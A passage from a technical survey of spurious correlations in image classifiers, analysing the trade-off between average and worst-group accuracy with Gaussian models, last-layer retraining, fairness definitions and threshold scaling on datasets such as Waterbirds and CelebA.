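A rule that uses only the core direction is right 93.3% of the time in every group. Turning the weights towards the spurious direction by an angle θ raises accuracy on the majority groups and lowers it on the minority groups. Average accuracy peaks at θ = 27 degrees, the solution of 19 × exp(−2.25 sin 2θ) = tan(θ + 45°). The average is then 96.6%, but minority accuracy is 74.4%. Going back to the core direction would lower average accuracy by 3.3 points and raise worst-group accuracy by 18.9 points, a loss of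 0.18 points on average for each point gained on the worst groups. If all groups were equally common, the core direction would also have the higher average, at 93.3% compared with 86.1%.

As the angle shrinks, each further point gained on the minority groups also lowers average accuracy by more. Moving from 27 to 10 degrees loses 1.1 points of average accuracy and gains 14.4 points on the minority groups. Moving from 10 degrees to zero loses another 2.2 points and gains only 4.5. Close to the core direction, the majority groups lose as much accuracy as the minority groups gain, so each point gained lowers average accuracy by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points. The last gains of Phan and colleagues' method on the larger CLIP model show a similar loss of 0.8 points per point gained.

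ERM with squared loss turns the weights by 32 degrees, further than is needed to maximize average accuracy. This lowers accuracy by another 6 points on the minority groups and by less than 0.1 points on average. Squared loss penalizes any distance between score and label, even when an image is already on the correct side and its score is too high. Some of the minority groups' errors therefore come from the choice of loss, and removing them would not lower average accuracy.

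The trade-off depends heavily on how well the core feature separates the classes. If each class mean lies 3 from the boundary along the core direction instead of 1.5, the core direction alone gives 99.87% accuracy in every group, and the best linear rule raises the average by only 0.06 points. Better separation may be why GroupDRO's rate was so much lower on CLIP's large vision transformer than on its ResNet-50.

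The example sets the spurious distance equal to the core distance, and a measurement on real embeddings suggests a similar ratio. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) studied UrbanCars, where both the background and an object beside the car are spurious. In the embedding space of a frozen pretrained network, two images of the same class on the same background had a mean cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584. In the parallelogram model, each drop is about half the squared distance between the group means, so the background distance is about 94% of the class distance. These are distances before rescaling for noise, so they support the example only roughly.

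Unequal noise can have the same effect as unequal distance. Zheng and colleagues analyse a different linear model, in which the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one, and find that ERM again puts a large weight on the spurious feature. They note that correcting this weighting slightly lowers average accuracy.

### Overlapping directions

If the core and spurious directions overlap, the last layer can no longer drop the spurious direction without losing some core signal. Suppose they are 60 degrees apart in the rescaled space, with the same lengths as before. Weights that ignore the background must be perpendicular to the spurious direction, which puts them 30 degrees from the core direction. The core signal falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × cos 30° = 1.30, and accuracy in every group falls from 93.3% to 90.3%. No other linear rule has a higher worst-group accuracy in this example. If the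 directions were only 30 degrees apart, the core signal would fall to 0.75 and accuracy in every group to 77.3%.

The rule with the highest average accuracy gets better when the core and spurious directions point partly the same way. Their effects then add up in the majority groups, whose centres move further apart, while the minority centres move closer together. The table compares this case with orthogonal directions and with directions at 120 degrees, which overlap in the opposite sense.

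| | 90° | 60° | 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 96.6 | 97.8 | 91.8 |
| Minority accuracy at that average | 74.4 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| Best equal accuracy | 93.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Average lost by equalizing | 3.3 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Minority accuracy gained | 18.9 | 17.8 | 18.7 |
| Rate | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

When the core and spurious directions are 60 degrees apart, equalizing accuracy across groups lowers average accuracy by more than twice as much as when they are orthogonal, and the minority groups gain slightly less. The loss is larger because part of what identifies a waterbird also identifies water, so the last layer cannot discard one without weakening the other. At 120 degrees, the best equal accuracy is just as low as at 60, but equalizing lowers the average only a little because the highest possible average is also low. Overlap of either sign therefore limits the accuracy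 of a rule that ignores the background, but its effect on the loss relative to ERM depends on the sign.

When the core and spurious directions are not orthogonal, a model trained on balanced data still uses the spurious direction. With the directions 60 degrees apart, Welfert and colleagues' formula for balanced weights gives 95.3% accuracy on the majority groups and 87.4% on the minority groups. The weight vector is rotated 20 degrees from the core direction, away from the spurious direction, but it would need to be rotated 30 degrees to ignore the spurious direction. The background is uninformative in balanced data, but removing its influence completely would lose so much core signal that minimising squared loss leaves some of that influence in place.

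Several findings suggest that real embeddings are entangled, although none measures the angle between core and spurious directions in the rescaled space. Mertia and colleagues used text prompts to derive directions for the two spurious attributes of UrbanCars. With the part due to the car's class removed, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) bears more directly on the core feature. It reviews evidence that projecting out an estimated spurious subspace also removes information about the main task and makes the classifier worse.

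In convolutional networks, some of the entanglement may arise just before the last layer, where the network averages each feature map into a single number. A feature map records how strongly a feature is present at each location in the image. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) found experimentally that core and spurious features activate the same maps at different locations. Averaging discards the locations, which could have separated the two, and mixes them in the same coordinates. Retraining the last layer cannot undo this because that layer receives only the averages.

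### Why training uses the background even when the bird suffices

In the Gaussian model, a classifier relies on the background because the background adds information about the label. It would gain nothing from the background if the core feature identified every bird perfectly. In Waterbirds, the shape of the bird does define the label, yet networks still use the background. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why this happens even in tasks designed to be easy. In their tasks, a linear rule on the core features alone classifies everything correctly. The spurious feature has only two values, occupies a separate coordinate, and is independent of the core features given the label.

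Suppose a dataset has only four distinct points, as in the parallelogram with no noise. The core feature equals the label (+1 or −1), and the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. The max-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap, ignores the spurious feature here, however strong the correlation, as long as all four points occur. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two reasons why training on real data can still produce a classifier that relies on the spurious feature.

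One reason classifiers use spurious features is geometric. A max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. On features computed from images of handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that these weights must grow as the number of training examples grows. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but they do not prove this. A small minority group can then be fit with much smaller weights than the whole dataset. If the spurious feature contributes w_spur to the margin of every majority example, the core features need to supply only 1 − w_spur there. On minority examples, where the spurious feature favors the wrong class, they must supply 1 + w_spur. Because few examples need this larger margin, using the spurious feature can require smaller weights overall than using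 the core features alone.

To make this precise, let r be the size of the core-feature weights needed to fit only the minority examples, divided by the size needed to fit all examples. With spurious values of +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

1 − 2√r ≤ w_spur ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the background then changes an example's score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. If r is close to 1, the upper bound keeps the spurious weight close to zero. The lower bound is uninformative when r is above ¼. An experiment with real images used CIFAR-10 pictures with an added line whose colour correlated with the class only during training. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 10 points when this correlation changed.

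The other reason is statistical, and it applies even to the four points. Gradient descent, which trains a network in many small steps, begins with nearly the same loss on every example, so its first step moves the core weight in proportion to 1 and the spurious weight in proportion to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Later steps can correct the spurious weight, but they shrink as the examples become correctly classified and their losses fall.

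In the four-point case with exponential loss, the spurious weight approaches ½ ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.47, while the core weight grows with the logarithm of training time. The spurious weight's relative influence therefore disappears only in the limit of infinite training time. The core weight takes about 5.7 million units of training time to reach ten times the spurious weight, and about 14 trillion to reach twenty times. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the same logarithmic rate holds for all their easy tasks without a geometric cause, and that convergence is slower when the correlation is stronger.

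They isolated this effect by copying majority images until they outnumbered minority images ten to one. Copies add no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the enlarged dataset still relied more on the spurious feature, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Together, the two mechanisms explain how a network can classify every training image correctly and still fail on new images from the minority groups, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did.

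These proofs concern linear classifiers on fixed features, whereas a network also learns its features. Later work suggests that this can increase reliance on spurious features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds that a network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training when the spurious feature's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength, where α describes how strongly the spurious feature is correlated with the label. With 95% agreement, this factor is 0.9, the same as in the first gradient step above, so the network learns the spurious feature faster even if it is only 12% stronger than the core feature. The analysis assumes that training changes the network's features very little. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) points out that once the shortcut fits the majority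 examples, their loss flattens and provides little gradient for learning core features.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a stronger result without that approximation. They trained both layers of a two-layer network on data whose label is determined by whether two input coordinates have the same sign. This is the core feature, and neither coordinate is informative alone. A third coordinate is spuriously correlated with the label and is informative by itself. The network learns the spurious coordinate first and exponentially fast, which suppresses learning of the core feature. As the number of input dimensions grows, majority accuracy approaches 100% and minority accuracy approaches zero, even with enough data to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent.

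The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. For a constant minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature and keeps the spurious one. This difference matters for last-layer retraining, which can only reweight features that the embedding already contains. In the parallelogram model, a suppressed core feature means a short Δ_core, which no choice of last-layer weights can compensate for.

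### How well the model matches real embeddings

Welfert and colleagues compared their theory with networks trained on Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of the MNIST digits in which colour agrees with the class 90% of the time. They froze all but the last layer of a ResNet-50 and retrained that layer on the validation data, using logistic loss with a penalty on large weights instead of squared loss. The figures below are worst-group error percentages. Mixup, the third balancing method, trains on blends of two embeddings from the same class but with different spurious attributes. In the theoretical model, it has the same worst-group error as the other two methods if the core and spurious directions are orthogonal.

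| Retraining method | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling larger groups | 7.0 | 19.3 | 9.9 |
| Upweighting smaller groups | 5.4 | 21.7 | 10.0 |
| Mixup | 6.2 | 22.9 | 10.0 |
| ERM | 9.1 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

ERM has the largest error on all three datasets, as the theorem predicts, and the other methods have similar errors. The table checks only this ordering and does not compare the predicted error rates with the rates on real images. Welfert and colleagues confirmed the predicted rates on simulated Gaussian data.

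Waterbirds is also a weak test of the theorem. Its validation set has balanced backgrounds, so retraining on it involves no spurious correlation, and the model would predict no difference between ERM and balancing. The 4.5-point gap probably arises because the validation set has 3.5 landbirds for every waterbird, which shifts the decision threshold. The theorem doesn't cover this effect because it assumes equally common classes. Class imbalance also complicates the CelebA results.

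The assumption of normal distributions is questionable too. *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (Chapman and Farvardin, 2024) examined three convolutional networks on four image datasets. After the first layer, normal distributions fitted the individual features very poorly. The features had long upper tails, and otherwise uncorrelated pairs tended to reach extreme values together. The tails also carried the information needed for classification, since removing the highest values destroyed accuracy while removing low ones did little harm.

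This evidence doesn't refute the accuracy formulas, because they require only the score w·z to be normal within each group. A weighted sum of 2,048 features can be closer to normal than any one of them, although the shared extremes make this less certain. Chapman and Farvardin also appear to pool images from all classes, and a mixture of several normal distributions need not look normal. The type of training may also matter. *Covariance Structure and Coordinate Heterogeneity Govern Binary Quantization of Contrastive Embeddings* (2026) cites a proof by Betser and colleagues that contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, produces approximately normal coordinates. CLIP is trained this way, but the result concerns a few coordinates at a time and doesn't establish that each group is normal.

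To justify a shared covariance matrix, Park and colleagues cite earlier findings that the covariance of deep embeddings is largely the same across groups, and that the spreads of different classes become more alike as training continues, which is part of neural collapse. But neural collapse describes the training images, and worst-group accuracy is measured on new images, where minority groups may be more spread out. If they are, the four groups would no longer have equal accuracy when the spurious signal is zero.

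Groups can also contain several clusters. *ProtoSeam* (2026) measured the distances of 150 images per ImageNet class from their class mean. In 706 of the 1,000 classes, the distances showed a clearly separate second cluster. For hard disks, one cluster contained disks built into computers and the other portable ones. The parallelogram allows two clusters per class, one for each value of a known spurious attribute, but no further clusters within a group.

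Even so, some predictions of simple Gaussian models hold up on real embeddings. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies a Gaussian model with two classes, no spurious attribute, and a number of retraining examples comparable to the number of embedding dimensions. The model predicts that a rare class needs more weight when retraining data are scarcer. Stromberg et al. found this pattern when they retrained the last layer of a ResNet-34 to recognize straight hair in CelebA.

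## Whether the loss is unavoidable

Most published methods lose average accuracy, and the Gaussian example shows how a loss can arise, but neither proves that every method must lose some. The argument that it must has three premises:

1. The average gives most of its weight to groups in which the spurious feature agrees with the label.
2. The available core features leave errors that the spurious feature would correct.
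3. The model used for comparison already has the highest average accuracy that its features and data allow.

The third premise implies that no other model can have a higher average. The first two imply that the model with the highest average relies on the spurious feature wherever the core features are unclear, because that feature is usually right in those cases. The model therefore gets exactly those cases wrong in the minority groups. Raising worst-group accuracy means changing some of these answers, and each change loses more correct answers in the majority groups than it gains in the minority groups, so the average falls.

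To illustrate the size of the loss, suppose 80% of the images in every group show the bird clearly, and the other 20% are so blurred that only the background is recognizable. The two classes are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. The model with the highest average accuracy identifies clear birds by their shape and uses the background for blurred images. It is right on all majority images and 80% of minority images, for an average of 99%. If it guessed at random on blurred images instead, it would be right 90% of the time in every group. This would raise worst-group accuracy by 10 points and lower average accuracy by 9.

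No rule can exceed 90% accuracy on the worst group here. Blurred landbirds on water look the same as blurred waterbirds on water, so a rule can raise accuracy on one group only by lowering it on the other. In general, if a share q of the images is blurred and the background matches the bird in a share p, guessing at random on the blurred images instead of following the background lowers average accuracy by q(p − ½).

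### When a premise fails

The table changes one premise at a time. In every row except the last, the model stops using the background on blurred images and guesses instead.

| Case | Average before | Worst before | Average after | Worst after | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All premises hold | 99 | 80 | 90 | 90 | −9 |
| Premise 1 fails: background matches in 50% of test images | 90 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
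| Premise 1 fails: background matches in 30% of test images | 86 | 80 | 90 | 90 | +4 |
| Premise 2 nearly fails: only 1% of images are blurred | 99.95 | 99 | 99.5 | 99.5 | −0.45 |
| Premise 3 fails: the model had ignored some visible birds | 98.5 | 70 | 99 | 80 | +0.5 |

The first premise depends only on the mix of groups in the average, as the conflicting Waterbirds tables showed.

The second premise weakens as the core features improve, and the loss disappears when no images are blurred. But Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features fully determine the label, if there are too few training examples to learn how they determine it.

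In the last row, the original model relied on the background for a further 10% of images, even though the bird was visible. Learning to recognize those birds raises both average and worst-group accuracy. Trained networks probably often fall short in this way, for the reasons that Nagarajan and colleagues identified, which could explain why GroupDRO lost no average accuracy on MultiNLI. It is hard to check whether a network falls short, however, because nobody knows the highest average accuracy that a given network and dataset allow. And once the model in the last row reaches 99% average and 80% worst-group accuracy, further gains on the worst group lower the average, as in the first row.

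### Levelling down

A lower average doesn't show that any group gained. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) borrow the term "levelling down" from the philosophical debate about equality. They use it for methods that make a better-off group worse off in ways that don't contribute to any gain for a worse-off group.

Their example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers could change the system's least confident "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, so it is a real trade-off. If a gap remains, they could also change uncertain "high risk" predictions for white patients to "low risk". The two groups' detection rates then move closer together, but only because the system misses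 more cancers among white patients.

A method that maximizes accuracy subject to equal detection rates will tend to raise the lower rate and reduce the higher one. Changing an uncertain prediction lowers accuracy very little, so closing the gap loses the least accuracy when the method changes uncertain predictions in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum detection rate for each group instead of equal rates.

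Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, compared fairness methods for image classification on 13 CelebA labels, with men and women as the groups. Most of the methods narrowed the gap between the groups, but every method except their own lowered accuracy for the worse-off group too.

They attribute this to large networks fitting their training images almost perfectly. Error rates on those images are close to zero for both groups, so a constraint that equalizes training errors has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images. A method that never measures errors on held-out images can't reliably shift accuracy from one group to the other. It can still narrow the gap by making the network worse for everyone, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap.

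Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging models by their accuracy on the worst group, which levelling down cannot raise. But worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal levelling down either. In the blurred-bird case, a model with 80% accuracy on the minority groups has the same worst-group accuracy whether it gets 100% or 85% on the majority groups. Only the average, or better, the full list of group accuracies, shows the difference.

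Only part of a published loss in average accuracy may be necessary. In Phan and colleagues' Waterbirds comparison, GroupDRO loses 3.9 points of average accuracy. Last-layer retraining beats it on both average and worst-group accuracy, so at least one point of that loss was unnecessary for the worst-group accuracy GroupDRO reached.

### Minimax Pareto fairness

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, give a definition that rules out such waste. Let r_a(h) be the risk of classifier h on group a, meaning its average loss there. One classifier dominates another if its risk is no higher in any group and lower in at least one. The Pareto front P consists of the classifiers that no other available classifier dominates. On this front, lowering one group's risk always raises another's, a property that Martinez and colleagues call "no unnecessary harm". A minimax Pareto fair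 classifier is one on the front whose highest group risk is as low as possible:

h* ∈ argmin over h in P of max over a of r_a(h).

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the highest group risk is one minus worst-group accuracy. In the blurred-bird case, guessing on blurred images satisfies the definition. The model with 85% and 80% is not on the Pareto front, because the model with 100% and 80% dominates it.

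This front compares models on each group's risk separately, whereas the trade-off curve used so far compares them only on average and worst-group accuracy. Still, no model on the trade-off curve can be a levelled-down version of another model, meaning one that is worse for some groups and better for none. As long as every group has some weight in the average, the other model would have higher average accuracy and at least the same worst-group accuracy, so the levelled-down model would not be on the curve.

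Martinez and colleagues also prove that a classifier with equal risk in all groups is no better for any group than the minimax Pareto fair one. Anyone who insists on equal risk can therefore start from the fair classifier, raise the risk of the better-off groups, and see exactly how much worse equality makes those groups.

Whether the loss is unavoidable depends as much on how the groups are drawn as on the definition. Martinez and colleagues show for two common losses that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, the front shrinks to a single point if the input reveals which group an example belongs to. At that point, every group has its lowest possible risk. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove a related result for training data: if the groups can be recovered from the input and the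 model class is flexible enough, ERM already achieves the lowest worst-group risk.

If the groups in the blurred-bird case were just "birds on water" and "birds on land", the condition would hold, because the background is visible in every image. Predicting from the background on blurred images would give 99% accuracy in both groups, and no rule would do better in either. The trade-off appears only when the groups also depend on the label, because a blurred image doesn't reveal the label. Singh and colleagues note that in Martinez and colleagues' original experiments, the minimax method differed little from ERM except on datasets whose groups depended on the label.

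Zietlow and colleagues found the same contrast on CelebA. They generated additional, more varied training images for whichever group was doing worst and averaged the results over 32 labels.

| Groups | Training images | Average before | Worst before | Average after | Worst after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 10,000 | 89.41 | 85.68 | 89.57 | 85.93 |
| Gender and label | 10,000 | 85.65 | 62.16 | 84.91 | 64.36 |
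| Gender and label | 160,000 | 87.37 | 61.74 | 85.77 | 68.06 |

With gender alone, average and worst-group accuracy both rose slightly. With gender and label, worst-group accuracy rose much more, but average accuracy fell. On the larger training set, average accuracy fell by 0.25 points for each point gained on the worst group.

### A curved relation between groups

The comparisons so far involve a few models at a time. Some earlier studies plotted many models together and found that accuracy on data like the training data (in-distribution accuracy) predicted accuracy on differently distributed data almost linearly. This pattern, called "accuracy on the line", suggests that a model with higher in-distribution accuracy is usually more accurate on other distributions too, so there would be little trade-off between the two accuracies.

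Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested this by training 500 ERM models on each of six datasets. The models combined five network architectures with five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. Three of the datasets (versions of MetaShift, Waterbirds and CIFAR-10) had a spurious correlation, and on these, minority accuracy plotted against majority accuracy formed a U-shaped curve. Up to the lowest point of the curve, models with higher majority accuracy had lower minority accuracy, and beyond it they had higher minority accuracy. In the other three datasets, some kinds of image were rare but unrelated to the label, and the curve was much flatter.

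In a controlled experiment, Liang and colleagues found that a stronger spurious correlation made the relation more curved. Models had to tell things that move by air (birds and planes) from things that move on land (horses and cars), and the spurious attribute was whether the image showed an animal or a vehicle. The experiment kept the number of images of each class and each attribute value fixed and changed only how strongly class and attribute were correlated. On MetaShift, the U shape also appeared with GroupDRO and two other robust training methods.

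These experiments define "majority" and "minority" differently. In Waterbirds, the majority is all birds on water and the minority is all birds on land, so the minority includes landbirds on land, whose background correctly indicates their label. However, the U shape also appeared in a simulation where the groups depended on whether the attribute agreed with the label.

The parallelogram model suggests a reason for the U shape. A stronger spurious signal helps the majority and hurts the minority, while a stronger core signal helps both. If models learn mainly the spurious feature first and the core feature later, a set of models at different stages would form a U. Training length can't be the whole explanation, because the U shape also appeared among models trained for the same number of passes, although these still differed in architecture and learning rate.

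### Choosing between two models by a coin toss

A thought experiment by Liang and colleagues shows why the falling part of the curve is not a loss that majority accuracy requires. For each image, the toss of a biased coin decides which of two models, A and B, classifies it. The accuracy in each group is then a weighted average of the two models' accuracies in that group, so changing the coin's bias can produce any point on the straight line between A and B.

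Suppose model A has 55% majority and 85% minority accuracy, B has 95% and 75%, and C has 65% and 78%. C gains 10 points of majority accuracy over A and loses 7 points of minority accuracy. Randomly sending a quarter of the images to B and the rest to A would match C's majority accuracy with 82.5% minority accuracy, so 4.5 of the 7 points lost are avoidable. When a plot of minority against majority accuracy is U-shaped, part of the minority loss is avoidable in the same way for every model that falls below the straight line between the curve's endpoints.

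If each image is randomly assigned to one of two models, the average accuracy is the weighted average of the two models' average accuracies, and the worst-group accuracy is at least the weighted average of their worst-group accuracies. The best achievable trade-off curve therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and new methods should do at least as well as this random mixture. In Phan and colleagues' Waterbirds comparison, randomly using last-layer retraining for 69% of images and ERM for the rest would give an average accuracy of 95.1% and a worst-group accuracy of at least 85.8%. Reweighting groups by size has the same average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, so it beats the mixture by at most 2.2 points on the worst group.

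Liang and colleagues offer a partial explanation of their own, based on class accuracies. They assume that, within a class, the image reveals nothing about the attribute, and prove that the accuracy gap between the two attribute values is then

gap = [P(Y=1) P(Y=0) / (P(Z=1) P(Z=0))] × |π₁ − π₀| × |TPR − TNR|.

Here Y is the class, Z is 1 for the majority attribute value, π₁ and π₀ are the shares of classes 1 and 0 that have this value, and TPR and TNR are the accuracies on classes 1 and 0. Suppose the classes are equally common, 90% of class 1 and 30% of class 0 have the majority attribute, and the model is right on 95% of class 1 and 75% of class 0. Accuracy is then 90% on the majority and 77.5% on the minority. The predictions don't depend on the background, so the gap arises because the majority contains a larger share of the class on which the model is more accurate.

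This shows that the decision threshold alone can create a gap between attribute values, but it doesn't explain the U shape. Moving a single model's threshold normally produces a curve that lies above the straight line between any two of its points, but the observed models lie below that line.

### Later evidence

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, later confirmed that higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data, even outside artificial benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived the conditions under which a change in the data reveals a model's reliance on spurious features. Most of the benchmarks they examined do not appear to meet these conditions, so a straight-line relation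 between the two accuracies on those benchmarks is weak evidence that there is no trade-off.

Averaging over a whole test set can also hide the inverse relation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the test data for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. The correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training was 0.86 across all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The subset they found with a negative correlation made up about half of CivilComments, but only 6% of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

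The negative correlations found in the search also held for models not used in it, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. Both results suggest that the search did not just pick out correlations that arose by chance.

None of these correlations rules out a better model that does well on both kinds of data, and at least one of them depends on how the models are trained. In experiments on coloured digits, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that accuracy on one kind of data fell as accuracy on the other rose when some training labels were wrong and the models fitted all of them. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

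## Decision thresholds and class-specific scaling

Moving a classifier's decision threshold can change both its average and worst-group accuracy without changing the weights in its last layer. The move changes the predictions for images with scores near the threshold, which raises accuracy on one class and lowers it on the other. Rotating the weights away from the spurious direction also changes both average and worst-group accuracy, but by changing which features the score depends on. Many published gains in worst-group accuracy combine the two effects.

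### Moving the threshold or turning the weights

In the parallelogram model of the latent space, each group's accuracy depends on the core signal C and the spurious signal S. Lowering the threshold for "waterbird" by t standard deviations changes the four accuracies to

waterbird on water: Φ(C + S + t)

waterbird on land: Φ(C − S + t)

landbird on land: Φ(C + S − t)

landbird on water: Φ(C − S − t).

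Shifting the threshold in favor of waterbirds raises accuracy for both waterbird groups and lowers it for both landbird groups. The two groups within each class remain 2S standard deviations apart at any threshold. Turning the weights towards the core direction reduces S, which raises accuracy for the minority groups of both classes.

The lowest of the four accuracies is Φ(C − S − |t|), which is highest at t = 0. Shifting the threshold therefore raises worst-group accuracy only if the threshold started off-centre. ERM puts it off-centre when one class is rare, because predicting that class then requires stronger evidence.

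The distance between a classifier's weight vectors before and after a repair, each rescaled to length 1, can separate a threshold shift from a change in the direction of the weights. It would be zero if the repair only shifted the threshold. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) uses the same distance to compare a network's last layer with a max-margin classifier.

### A rare class that contains the worst group

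Suppose a test set has 10,000 faces with roughly the same mix of groups as CelebA. A classifier gives each face a score and answers "blond" if the score is above a threshold. Within each group, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −3.2 for non-blond men, −2.0 for non-blond women, −0.2 for blond men and 1.0 for blond women. Being blond therefore raises the mean score by 3, and being a woman raises it by 1.2. The table shows how many faces the classifier gets right at three thresholds.

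| Group | Faces | Threshold 0 | Threshold −0.5 | Threshold −1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 4,400 | 4,300 | 4,106 | 3,590 |
| Non-blond men | 4,100 | 4,097 | 4,086 | 4,027 |
| Blond women | 1,410 | 1,186 | 1,316 | 1,385 |
| Blond men | 90 | 38 | 56 | 73 |
| Average accuracy | | 96.2% | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 42% | 62% | 81% |

At a threshold of 0, the classifier gets almost every non-blond face right but misses more than half of the blond men. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 adds 148 correct answers on blond faces and loses 205 on non-blond ones. Average accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, while worst-group accuracy rises by 20. The next step down adds 86 correct answers and loses 575, because many non-blond women have scores in that range. Below −1.1, non-blond women would become the worst group.

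Moving the threshold does not change how much the classifier depends on gender. If gender had no effect on the score and the core signal stayed the same, a central threshold would give 93.3% accuracy in every group. With gender still affecting the score, no threshold raises worst-group accuracy above 82%. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −1.1 also reduces precision on the blond class from 92% to 62%. Threshold shifts therefore probably explain part of the negative relation that Yang and colleagues found between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision.

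### Scaling the class scores

Seo and Han (2025), in *Re-Evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, turn this shift into a procedure that can follow any training method:

1. Train a classifier and freeze it.
2. For each validation image, multiply the score of every class k by a factor s_k and predict the class with the highest product.
3. Repeat this for many values of the factors. With two classes only the ratio of the factors matters, so it is enough to vary one of them.
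4. Use the group labels of the validation images to compute average and worst-group accuracy for each value, and keep the value that does best on the measure of interest.
5. Apply that value to the test images.

Plotting the two accuracies for all values of the factor gives a trade-off curve for a single trained network.

If the scores are probabilities and s is the factor for "blond", the classifier predicts "blond" whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + s). A factor of 1 gives the usual threshold of 50%, and a factor of 5.7, the ratio of non-blond to blond faces in CelebA, gives about 15%. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues point out in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) that multiplying a probability by s has the same effect as adding ln s to the raw class score before the network converts it into a probability. The factor therefore changes only the constant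 b in the last layer, and faces keep the same ranking by their score for "blond".

Correcting thresholds after training is an older idea. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, saw that the scores of different groups were consistently shifted relative to one another. They used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each value of the attribute, and got results competitive with methods that change the training. They also found that larger networks could do better on the worst group once the threshold was corrected or the last layer was retrained. But earlier work, as LaBonte and colleagues recount in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, had suggested that wider networks trained on imbalanced classes had lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Part of the harm that researchers attributed to network size may thus have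 been in the last layer.

Wei and colleagues independently tested scaling before Seo and Han published their test. The table gives worst-group accuracies from both papers. The last column shows the share of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO that scaling closes.

| Dataset and source | ERM | Scaled ERM | GroupDRO | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, Seo and Han | 34.5 | 82.8 | 88.4 | 90% |
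| CelebA, Wei and colleagues | 44.9 | 79.4 | 88.2 | 80% |
| Waterbirds, Seo and Han | 76.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 45% |
| Waterbirds, Wei and colleagues | 70.7 | 77.1 | 89.9 | 34% |

The two papers start from different ERM models but find the same pattern. A single threshold or scaling factor chosen after training achieves most of GroupDRO's gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM on CelebA, but less than half of it on Waterbirds.

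### Why CelebA and Waterbirds differ

Yang and colleagues split a classifier's probability for class y into three parts. If the input consists of core features x_core and an attribute a, Bayes' theorem gives

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

The first part is the evidence from the core features, the second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third, P(y), is how common the class is. A class factor multiplies the product by the same number for every image, so it can cancel P(y) but not the attribute part, which differs between a bird on land and the same bird on water.

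Wei and colleagues prove that if the class proportions change from π_y in training to g_y in use, while the distribution of images within each class stays the same, the best classifier only needs to multiply the original probability of each class by g_y/π_y. This result does not apply to Waterbirds, because the mix of backgrounds within each class differs between the training and test sets.

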